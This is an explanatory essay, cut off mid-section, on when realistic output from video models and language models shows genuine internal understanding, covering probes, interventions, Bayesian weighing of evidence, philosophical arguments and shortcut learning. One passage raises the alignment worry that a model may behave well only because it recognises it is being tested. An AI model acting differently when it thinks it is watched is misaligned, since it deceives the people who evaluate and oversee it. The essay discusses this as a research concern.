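# When Generative Fidelity Counts as Evidence of Internal Understanding

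## The inference from convincing output to internal representation

Generative fidelity is how closely an AI model's output matches real examples of what it depicts, judged by the output alone. By late 2026 the match is often very good in video, games and conversation, and people tend to infer that the model has an internal representation of the thing depicted. They are sometimes right, but the output can look exactly the same whether or not the model has such a representation.

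A generated video of a falling ball is about the simplest case. *PhysWeep* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) notes that a perfectly smooth arc can have the wrong gravity built into it. If the ball leaves a hand, speeds up, hits the floor and bounces back a little lower than before, a viewer who asks only whether the clip looks natural will miss the error and conclude that the model knows how things fall.

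Companies that build video models draw the viewer's conclusion in public. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the technical report on its video model Sora, argued from minute-long, high-quality clips that scaling up such models is a promising route to simulators of the physical world, though it conceded that Sora got shattering glass wrong. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*, from May 2026, credits a newer model with an "intuitive understanding" of gravity and fluid dynamics. In October Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, presented Google DeepMind's interactive system as "world simulation" with "advanced physics". Researchers are less united. Some think video models discover physical laws and others think they only predict pixels very well, which is how Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) set out the dispute in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical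 Principles?*

The inference has the same form whatever the subject:

1. The model's output about X is hard to tell from real examples of X.
2. Anything that produces such output must represent X.
3. So the model represents X.

The same inference can be made about subjects other than falling bodies. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model then produced legal moves, from which a reader might conclude that it keeps track of the board. If a chatbot remarks halfway through an odd assignment that it looks like a test, a reader might conclude that the model knows its own situation. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a friend's fraud, and gets careful and humane advice, might conclude that the model grasps what matters morally.

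The argument depends almost entirely on premise 2, which comes from experience with people and is a decent rule for them. Someone who writes a good summary of a long article can almost always pick a good summary out of a list. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that models are an exception because they are trained directly to produce expert-looking output, and so can learn to produce it without the understanding that comes first in people. The experiments compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human workers on 13 language datasets. On 10 of them, at least one model was better than people at producing an answer but worse at choosing the right one from a set of candidates. On a summarisation task, GPT-4 chose correctly every time when the wrong options were far off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. Those models are old now and the figures should not be applied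 to current ones, but they do show that a model can be good at producing answers without being equally good at recognising them.

A model can also show understanding of something it fails to generate. *The Future of Facts* (2026) treats the 2023 result as a reversal of the usual pattern, in which checking an answer is easier than producing one. *GENIUS* (2026), a test suite for image generators, includes cases where a model answered questions about what a prompt required and then failed to draw it. A bad picture is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the representation.

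Tests designed for people have the same problem. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, discuss stories about false beliefs, which psychologists use to test whether children understand that other people's beliefs can differ from their own. GPT-3 did about as well on them as nine-year-olds, but small changes that kept the required reasoning the same sharply lowered its score. A child's good score is evidence of understanding because psychologists have independent reasons to think they know how children arrive at the answer, and nobody had such reasons for a language model.

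### How the two kinds of generator work

The Othello model, like most chatbots, is a transformer that predicts the next token. In text, a token is a word or part of one, but in the Othello model it is one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier positions, a small sub-network transforms the result, and the layer adds what it computes to the existing vector. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs again. Researchers call this autoregressive generation because each output becomes part of the next input.

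Training uses real sequences. At each position the network gives a probability to the token that actually came next, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −Σ log p(token t | tokens before t)

Training adjusts the weights, the network's stored parameters, to bring this sum down.

Video diffusion models work quite differently. An autoencoder, a separate network that compresses video, first defines a smaller space of numbers in which a whole clip becomes one array, the latent. To generate a clip the system fills a latent with random noise, and a number called the seed fixes which noise. A transformer then takes in the noisy latent, the current noise level and the user's prompt, and returns a direction in which to move. The system takes a small step that way and asks again. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, write the step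 as

Z(next) = Z(now) + Δt · v(Z(now), t)

where Z is the latent, t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a clean clip), and v is the network's output. After the last step the autoencoder turns the latent back into frames. In the standard design all the frames sharpen together, so the ball's landing takes shape alongside its release. Nothing in the procedure works out where the ball is at one moment and then derives where it must be at the next, unless the network has learned to do something of the kind internally.

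In this training method, the network receives a mixture of noise and a real clip's latent, and predicts the direction from the noise to the latent. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true directions. Sora's training is a variant in which the network predicts clean video patches from noisy ones.

Neither loss contains a term for gravity, for which squares are occupied, or for harm. One rewards assigning high probability to the next token, and the other rewards closeness to a clean clip. Esmati and colleagues argue that a video model can therefore look realistic without representing acceleration as constant under gravity, as long as the motion it produces is statistically similar to the motion in its training data. Chatbots are slightly more complicated because, after next-token training, they are trained further on ratings of whole answers. People or other models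 give these ratings, and may follow an explicit list of values. But raters typically judge the answer, so one that merely resembles good advice can earn the same rating as one that comes from weighing the right considerations.

The model may still have the representation. It could lower its loss equally well by storing a huge number of typical falls or by finding one rule that covers them all. Optimists add that the rule may be the easier solution once there is too much data to store. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, took the optimistic side in 2023, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he disputed the claim that next-token prediction cannot surpass human performance. The training objective leaves the question open, so answering it requires examining the model itself.

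### What the terms mean

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The Othello model computes 512 activations for each move at each layer.

A probe is a simple predictor that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a model's activations. For example, they might run a language model over several thousand sentences, save the activations, and fit a linear formula that predicts from them whether each sentence has a singular or a plural subject. If the formula predicts well on new sentences, the quantity is decodable, but the model may not represent it. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond would not represent it.

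An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's activations to test whether the output changes as predicted. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it again with Germany in place of France, replacing one component's activations with those saved from the first run. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, the component carried information that the model uses.

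Those two tools allow a fairly strict definition of representation. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something, that the model uses because it carries that information, and that can be wrong. Millière and Buckner give essentially these three conditions as the mainstream philosophical view. An internal state that stands for "plural subject" would meet them if it normally tracks plural subjects, if it makes the model choose a plural verb, and if a distracting phrase can trigger it by mistake, so that the model writes "the key to the cabinets are". A probe tests only the first condition, and the pond fails the other two.

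A world model is an internal representation of a domain's states and how one state leads to the next. A robot vacuum cleaner would have one if its network represented the robot's position on a floor plan and where a left turn would take it. But the term is used loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds it applied to predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators, while *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey on robotics, identifies internal representations of dynamics that allow prediction as the common core.

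The floor-plan example adapts one from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025). *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* defines "world model" by a network's internals rather than its accuracy, because a program could predict the next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the move sequence in a table, and it seems unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. The paper requires that a simple function of the network's activations give the same result as a simple description of the world itself, here the robot's actual position in the room. This requirement is weaker than the definition above because it covers only the current state and leaves the effects of actions to later work. Under it, a product sold as a world model need not contain one.

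Conditions are in range if they were common in the training data and out of range otherwise. For a thrown ball, Khanbayov and Kurban count gravity between 5 and 15 metres per second squared as in range (Earth's is 9.8) and values such as 1.6 (roughly the Moon's) or 25 as out of range. A model that relies on stored examples can produce the same videos in range as one that has learned a general rule, but their videos should differ out of range.

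### Two scores

R-squared is the share of the variation in some quantity that a prediction accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

R² can measure how accurately a probe reads a ball's speed from a video model's activations. It is 1 if every reading is exact and 0 if the readings do no better than guessing the average speed each time, and it can drop below 0 on new data. R² can also measure how well a curve fits a path. Khanbayov and Kurban fit a physical law to the tracked motion in each clip and set aside clips with an R² under 0.8 as not physical motion. A high R² here means only that the ball follows some parabola, which a ball falling at half of Earth's gravity also does perfectly.

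AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) suits yes-or-no questions, such as whether a transcript comes from a test or from ordinary use. Suppose a probe scores ten transcripts of each kind, with higher scores meaning "test". Pairing each test transcript with each ordinary one gives 100 pairs, and if the test transcript scores higher in 85 of them, the AUROC is 0.85. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Plain accuracy can mislead when most transcripts are of one kind. If nine in ten are ordinary, a detector that always answers "ordinary" is 90% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5.

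### Why the answer matters, and the order of the tests

A model can get familiar cases right by a shortcut, a rule that relies on a feature merely correlated with the relevant one. Such a model can fail when conditions change, and no one could predict the failure from its earlier record. Robotics researchers hope to train and evaluate robots inside generated video, but Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026) found in *PhysicsLENS* that 34 of 47 plausible-looking clips ignored the physical property in the description, such as an object's weight or a surface's friction. For alignment, the worry is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test, or give good moral advice only on dilemmas that resemble published ones. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) calls the question crucial for building robust and aligned systems, and describes the findings so far as mixed.

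An assessor can take the tests in this order:

1. State exactly what the model is supposed to represent, and how much the output by itself supports that.
2. Rule out shortcuts that would give the same output.
3. Vary the conditions, including out of range, and measure whether the output follows.
4. Check whether separate outputs describe one consistent world.
5. Read the internal state with probes and edit it with interventions.

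Work on the internal state comes last because it needs access to activations, which companies seldom give outsiders. It is also the only step with no counterpart in examining people. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) predicts that this work will reveal much more about AI understanding than exams and hard problem sets can. Claims about a model's knowledge of its own situation or of human values call for the same sequence, though in those cases it is harder to say what a correct internal state would look like.

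## Stating the claim and weighing what the output shows by itself

People who say that a video model "understands gravity" can mean very different things, and good evidence for one of them may be poor evidence for another. At least five claims go under that phrase:

1. Production: the model produces convincing clips of falling objects.
2. Decodability: a probe can read the strength of gravity from the model's activations.
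3. Use: the model relies on that information when it generates the motion.
4. Generality: the model uses the same information for a dropped cup, a thrown ball and a waterfall, in unfamiliar conditions as well as familiar ones, and its outputs agree with each other.
5. Grasp: the model understands gravity in some richer sense, such as having an idea of why a heavy ball and a light one fall together.

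Watching clips is enough to check production. Establishing decodability or use directly requires access to the model's activations, though behaviour can be indirect evidence of both. Establishing generality requires many outputs under varied conditions. People disagree about what would establish grasp, or whether anything could. Decodability, use and generality build on each other, because a model can't use information it doesn't have, and can't use information generally without using it at all. But a model can have the information without the production, as with the image generators in *GENIUS* that understood a prompt but couldn't draw it.

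Google's phrase about an "intuitive understanding" of gravity sounds like a claim that the model grasps how gravity works, or at least that it can depict gravity correctly across many situations. A reader who has only seen the clips has evidence only that the model can produce those clips.

### From information to representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives the most careful treatment, for language models, of the earlier definition of representation (information, use, possible error). Suppose BERT, a language model from 2018, classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This suggestion makes sense only if some state inside BERT represents parts of speech and can represent the wrong one. Machine learning papers often call any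 intermediate activation a "representation", but in that sense every network represents everything it processes, and the researcher's suggestion would explain nothing.

Harding gives a test for each criterion. A probe tests for information. To test for use, the researcher removes the information from the activations, changing the rest as little as possible, and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. To test for error, the researcher finds inputs where the state is wrong, corrects it, and checks whether the answer improves. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory and does not claim they are necessary and sufficient.

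The error criterion helps to explain failures. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) works through a small circuit that compares two pairs of faces, in which one internal variable stands for "these two show the same expression". If the circuit sets that variable to "same" for two faces that differ, and then outputs the wrong label, the faulty variable explains the error. *Representation in large language models* (2025), however, leaves the criterion out, and also objects that Harding ties representation to one task at a time, which makes the resulting claims less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the criterion redundant too, but adds two others. Coherence requires a model's beliefs to fit together logically, and uniformity requires the model to encode truth in the same way across subjects. These additions roughly separate generality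 from mere use, since a model could use a good representation of gravity for balls but have none for water.

### Richer kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take understanding to mean seeing how things connect, and look for mechanisms inside language models that make such connections. They distinguish three kinds of understanding. Conceptual understanding is having one internal feature that brings together the different forms in which a thing appears. Their main example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and in pictures, and reached its strongest values only for that bridge. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, which shows that the feature affected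 the output. State-of-the-world understanding links features into particular facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball, and keeps track of changes. Principled understanding replaces many memorised facts with a compact rule that covers them.

The evidence for principled understanding includes "grokking", in which a small network memorises its training examples, seems to make no progress for a long time, and then rather suddenly starts getting new examples right. Its internal complexity usually falls as this happens. But Beckmann and Queloz stress that memorised fragments and crude heuristics keep operating alongside the better mechanisms in the same model. So "does this model understand arithmetic?" may have no single answer, and an assessor does better to ask which mechanism produced the answer to a particular sum.

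*Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) argues that even a complete world model may fall short of understanding. It borrows a thought experiment from Douglas Hofstadter, in which a vast arrangement of dominoes works as a computer that tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, one particular domino never falls. A world model that tracks which dominoes are standing and which knock over which could correctly predict that this one stays up. But the only explanation it could provide is that neighbouring dominoes didn't fall either. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, and primality isn't the state of any domino.

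An obvious reply is to add "641 is prime" to the states that the world model tracks. Gupta and Pruthi answer that this would save the framework by making it so flexible that it explains less and is harder to falsify. The reply seems better than they allow, at least for assessing a model. A network that represented primality and used it to predict the dominoes would pass the tests for use and generality, with primality as the X. The example mainly shows that an assessor must say which X the claim is about.

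Gupta and Pruthi's other two cases are harder to accommodate. Henri Poincaré observed that a person can check every step of a proof and still not see why the steps come in that order. And someone can picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits, as in Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, without knowing that Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms give off light only at sharp, separate frequencies. A video model could represent gravity with full generality and still lack this kind of understanding. Gupta and Pruthi argue only that having a world model isn't the same as understanding, not that AI models can't understand. The difference can be set aside for many practical purposes. Someone training a robot inside generated video, for example, needs the model to be general but doesn't need it to understand.

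### How far a convincing clip should move an assessor

Take the claim that a video model represents gravity, in the sense that includes use. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change an assessor's confidence, and it is easiest to apply in odds:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | represents) / P(evidence | does not represent)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that would very probably turn up either way has a ratio near 1 and should barely change our confidence in the claim, however impressive it looks.

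Suppose an assessor starts with a probability of 0.3 that the model represents gravity, which is odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. A model that represents gravity produces convincing clips with probability 0.9. A model that doesn't might still produce them with probability 0.6, because its training data includes a huge number of real falls. These numbers are made up, but not unreasonable. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so convincing clips raise the odds to about 0.64 and the probability from 0.3 to about 0.39.

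The assessor then asks for a ball falling on the Moon and measures the acceleration in the clip. A model that represents gravity passes this out-of-range test with probability 0.8, and one that doesn't passes with probability 0.05. The outcomes work out as follows:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model represents gravity |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.30 |
| Convincing clips | 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 | 0.39 |
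| Convincing clips, then a pass | 0.8 / 0.05 = 16 | 0.91 |
| Convincing clips, then a failure | 0.2 / 0.95 ≈ 0.21 | 0.12 |

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the results are independent given each hypothesis. Models with convincing clips must be no more likely to pass the Moon test than other models, both among those that represent gravity and among those that don't. That could easily be false. A model without the representation might look convincing because it trained on an enormous amount of video, which could include real footage from the Moon. If such a model passes with probability 0.3 instead of 0.05, a pass raises the assessor's probability that the model represents gravity only to about 0.63.

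The same assumption explains why watching more clips helps so little. Whatever allowed the model to fake the first clip probably allowed it to fake the next nine as well. An assessor who treated ten convincing clips as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times and arrive at a probability of 0.96, which is probably too high.

### The case against inferring from behaviour

The premise that anything producing such output must represent X would replace the 0.6 in this calculation with zero. One convincing clip would then be enough to show that the system represents X. Philosophers have argued against this premise for decades.

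Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) challenges the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for, say, an hour and tries to tell which is which. Block imagines that programmers write and store every possible hour-long conversation in which the machine's side is sensible. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as this one has and returns the next line. It would pass the test just by searching a list. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing. If that is right, better behavioural tests could in principle be enough to establish intelligence.

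The more common reply is that nobody could build the table. Suppose a conversation runs to only 100 words and each word could sensibly have been any of ten. The table would need 10^100 entries, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Any real machine that converses well must therefore compute its answers from parts that it reuses. This is a good reply to Block's machine as a practical worry, and it gets stronger as the domain grows, since a table is easy to build for tic-tac-toe but impossible for an hour's conversation. But it doesn't reduce the 0.6 to zero, because a real network can easily hold the many shortcuts and partly memorised patterns that fall between a table and a proper representation.

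Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argues for a stronger claim, that running a program is never enough for understanding. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules, in English, for matching symbols with other symbols. By following the rules, he sends out answers that readers outside take for a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists replies including the Systems Reply, according to which the man is only a component and the whole room understands, and the Robot Reply, according to which the symbols would gain meaning if cameras and limbs connected the program to the world.

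Searle's argument concerns grasp. It would count equally against evidence from a model's activations, because the rule book could contain a flawless method for tracking a game board and Searle would still understand nothing. Someone who fully accepts the argument assigns a prior of zero to grasp in anything that merely runs a program, and no likelihood ratio can raise that prior. They can still assess decodability, use and generality as before.

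In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a thought experiment about learning from text, which Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues retell in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts answering in place of one of them. It copes with small talk, but when the other islander asks for help fending off a bear, it has nothing useful to offer because it has never had access to the things the words refer to. Bender and Koller conclude that a system, however large, can't learn meaning if it is trained only on the form of language.

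The octopus argument, unlike Searle's room, predicts a failure that a judge could observe. But a chatbot that gives sensible advice about bears doesn't refute it, since the chatbot's training text says a lot about bears and the octopus had seen no text about them. A stronger objection is to the premise that meaning requires contact with the thing meant. Van Duijn and colleagues report two such replies. The first is that the meaning of many concepts, such as "prime number", lies mostly in their relations to other concepts, which text can teach. The second is that people refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived it, by belonging to a community that uses the name. They also describe a 2021 experiment in which the arrangement of colour words inside text-only models resembled the arrangement of colours in human perception. This is evidence of decodability, and it would be surprising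 if text carried only form. In a 2022 survey, language-processing researchers split about evenly on whether a text-only model could understand language in a non-trivial sense. The octopus argument applies less strongly to a video model, which trains on recordings of falling objects and not just on sentences about them.

### A theorem about general agents

For one class of systems there is a proof that competent behaviour does require information about the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal and then chooses actions to reach it. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

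- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probabilities of what follows each action never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent observes the state completely and chooses without randomness.
- Goals can be sequences of up to n sub-goals, or choices between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

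Then anyone who can query the agent with different goals can work out the environment's transition probabilities from its choices alone. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses the agent's choices to estimate probabilities in its environment. For example, a robot can push a sticky door, which opens 70% of the time and then swings shut. An observer gives the robot an either-or goal: turn left first and then have the door open at most k times in 50 pushes, or turn right first and have it open more than k times. A competent robot picks the option more likely to succeed, so it turns left when k is 40 and right when k is 30. The observer tries every k and finds that the robot switches at about 35. Dividing 35 by 50 gives 0.7, so the robot's first moves are enough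 to estimate the door's probability of opening. Fifty pushes make a goal of 101 steps, and with δ = 0.1 the formula bounds the error at about 0.07. With five pushes, the bound rises to 0.22.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. It recovered the probabilities with low average error, even though every agent failed completely at some of the goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since extended the theorem to agents that act randomly and to environments that agents only partly observe. It also shows that a narrower range of goals is enough. The estimates are worse for agents that act randomly, and the proof requires δ to be below one half.

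This result is a substantial answer to the idea that flexible behaviour might not require a model of the world, but it proves less than the paper's title may suggest. Richens and colleagues say the theorem shows that the information exists in the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), not that the agent uses it for planning. The result is therefore closest to decodability, except that the information is read from behaviour instead of activations. The paper also proves that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needn't contain a world model.

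The theorem doesn't apply to a pure generator. A video model that turns a prompt into a clip isn't steering an environment towards goals, and nobody has bounded how often it would fail at doing so. Treating each new frame or token as an action, and the sequence so far as the state, wouldn't make the theorem apply. Each action would only add itself to the sequence, so the recovered "world model" would contain no physics. The sequence also couldn't return to an earlier state, which breaks the assumption that every state is reachable from every other.

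Interactive generators, which take a user's action and return the next frame, raise a different difficulty because, under the theorem, any sufficiently accurate approximation of the transition probabilities is a world model. A generator that predicted the result of every action correctly would qualify even if it looked frames up in a table. Chatbots that carry out long tasks with tools are closer to what the theorem describes, although their environments are neither finite nor unchanging.

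### Similar output, different internals

Without a theorem for generators, the size of the 0.6 has to be measured. The best-known early evidence comes from *The Generative AI Paradox*, whose multiple-choice results appear in the previous section. The study also questioned models about their own output. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story mentioned only one sketched design. *The Generative AI Paradox* assumed, without measuring it, that people would answer such questions about their own writing almost perfectly. Its picture experiments have a more serious weakness, because Midjourney drew the images and separate systems judged them. A gap between the two therefore can't show that any single model draws better than it understands.

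Later results are mixed. *GuessBench* (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to draw 100 objects as Minecraft buildings and to identify such buildings made by players. It drew 80% acceptably and identified 40%. The comparison is a little unfair, since many different drawings of a castle are acceptable but a guess has to match the right answer. *The Future of Facts* found the opposite order under tighter control. The experimenters taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and the models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. The experimenters then changed the cure. The models gave the new cure when asked for it, but they also still accepted the old one as correct when asked about it. A user who only asked for the cure would have concluded that the new fact had replaced the old one.

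So neither producing X nor recognising it reliably comes first. Both are still behaviour, and even testing every possible behaviour can fail to reveal what is inside a network. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour. Running one of these networks over every pixel draws a single picture, which is the network's entire behaviour.

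One of the networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, with no target in mind. Kumar and colleagues took the same architecture with new random weights and used gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, to make it copy the skull. The two pictures are effectively identical. Because the input is a grid of pixels, the researchers could also draw what each internal neuron computes. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and particular neurons correspond to the eyes, the nose or the mouth. In the copy, the neurons show a disorderly patchwork, and the left and right halves match only at the output.

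In the Picbreeder network, changing a single weight sometimes makes the skull wink or widens its mouth, while in the copy, changing any single weight distorts the picture in a meaningless way. The distortions also appeared when the researchers moved the copy's weights in random directions, which is evidence against the possibility that the copy has the same tidy features but spreads them across combinations of weights.

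The skull's appearance has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so it is not evidence for or against the network having a unified representation of symmetry. The reason is familiar in statistics. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) separates matching the distribution of the data, which is how people usually score generators, from recovering the variables that produced the data. Matching the distribution guarantees recovering the variables only if just one setting of the model's internals would fit the data.

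It is uncertain how far the skull example carries over to large models. The networks are tiny, the paper examines only three pictures in depth, and training a network to copy one fixed image doesn't favor rules that would help with other images. Kumar and colleagues offer a hint of similar disorder in GPT-3, a 2020 language model, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong in all three. They concede that such errors have become harder to find in newer models, but add that the internal disorder could persist without them.

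### Competence and performance

In the table above, a model that failed the Moon test still had a probability of 0.12, not zero. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, which is what someone does with that capacity on a given occasion. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she doesn't follow the wording of the question. Similarly, Van Duijn and colleagues describe how a language model with no training in answering questions may be unable to reply in the required format but still give the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one. Comparisons with people can also be lopsided, because human participants often get instructions and practice trials that the models don't.

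In image generators, the obstacle can lie between two parts of the same system. *GIR-Bench* (2025) found models that correctly identified the object a prompt hinted at but drew something else. It attributes this partly to the narrow connection between the language model that does the reasoning and the component that draws. *GENIUS* suggests a similar cause for its "know-but-cannot-draw" cases.

The distinction can become an excuse, since a determined enthusiast can attribute any failure to performance. Success can mislead as well. Van Duijn and colleagues mention models that correctly define an ABAB rhyme scheme but then fail to write one, in ways that no person who could give the definition would. Using a likelihood ratio helps limit bias on both sides, because the assessor has to state in advance how often a model with the representation would fail anyway. In the Moon example that figure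 was 0.2, which is fairly generous. Suppose the assessor first checks that the model can draw a lunar scene, that it follows instructions about speed, and that the software tracking the ball works, which lowers the figure to 0.02. A failure would then reduce the probability that the model has the representation from 0.39 to about 0.01.

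## Ruling out shortcuts

In the gravity calculation, a model that doesn't represent gravity still produces convincing clips with probability 0.6. Shortcuts probably account for much of that 0.6. Each shortcut an assessor rules out lowers that probability, which makes the same clips stronger evidence that the model represents gravity.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that works on both the training data and the usual test data but fails on data that differ systematically from them, where the intended rule would still work. Researchers usually split their data at random, train a network on one part and test it on the rest. This test reveals overfitting, where a rule works only on the training part, but a shortcut passes it. In a small demonstration, a network learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where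 the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the layout changed, because it had learned positions instead of shapes. Nothing in its training data indicated that it should use shape. A rule is therefore a shortcut only relative to some claim about what the network has learned, which is one reason to state the claim first.

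Training rewards a shortcut because the loss measures only how well the network predicts. Suppose that half of a set of pictures show cows, and that a grassy background agrees with the label "cow" 95% of the time. A network that looks only at the grass, and gives the matching label a probability of 0.95, has an average loss of

0.95 × (−ln 0.95) + 0.05 × (−ln 0.05) ≈ 0.20

Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, so using the grass alone removes about 70% of the loss. A large network can then remove most of the rest by memorising the few cows on beaches. If every cow stood on grass, the loss could fall to zero without the network using the cow. Whether the network then learns to use the cow or the grass depends on which is easier to learn. Geirhos and colleagues note that standard training methods favour simple functions. More data from the same source doesn't help much, since the cows in it will be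 standing on grass too.

### Clever Hans and two language tests from 2019

In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran experiments in which Hans got 50 of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he couldn't. Hans also failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. People tensed slightly as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and he stopped there. His owner didn't know he was giving a cue, so the commission was right that nobody was cheating, but its finding didn't show that Hans could do arithmetic.

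Two studies of BERT, a 2018 language model, did something similar for text. Their scores are outdated, but researchers still use their designs.

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examines a test in which each item gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible assumptions, only one of which makes the reason support the claim. For example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for untrained people. Niven and Kao then gave BERT only the two assumptions, which leaves no argument to understand, and its best run still reached 71%. One cue was the word "not", which appeared in only one of the two assumptions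 in 64% of the items. That assumption was right 61% of the time.

This shows that a shortcut was available, but the full model might not have used it. So Niven and Kao added a copy of each item with the claim negated, which made the other assumption the right one. Each cue word in the assumptions then appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best run fell to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

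*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests whether models can tell if one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but a model can get this right by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. In the standard training set, 2,158 examples fit that assumption and only 261 contradict it. McCoy and colleagues wrote new sentence pairs, half of which contradicted it or one of two narrower versions of it. BERT scored 84% on the standard test, but on the contradicting pairs, it and three other models mostly scored under 10%. Scores that low are more informative than scores at chance, because a model that was merely confused would be right about half the time.

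BERT got none of the pairs right that simply swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Earlier work had shown that BERT could do grammatical tasks that require telling subjects from objects, so it probably had the information but didn't use it here. Crowd workers scored 75% where the assumption worked and 77% where it didn't, so the pairs weren't unreasonably hard. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar examples to the training data, the models generally did very well. But BERT scored zero on one type of passive sentence left out of the training data, so it may partly have replaced one shortcut with narrower ones.

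### Shortcuts in newer models

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why exams designed for people can mislead when a model takes them. Such exams work because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake. A model's mistakes needn't follow the same patterns.

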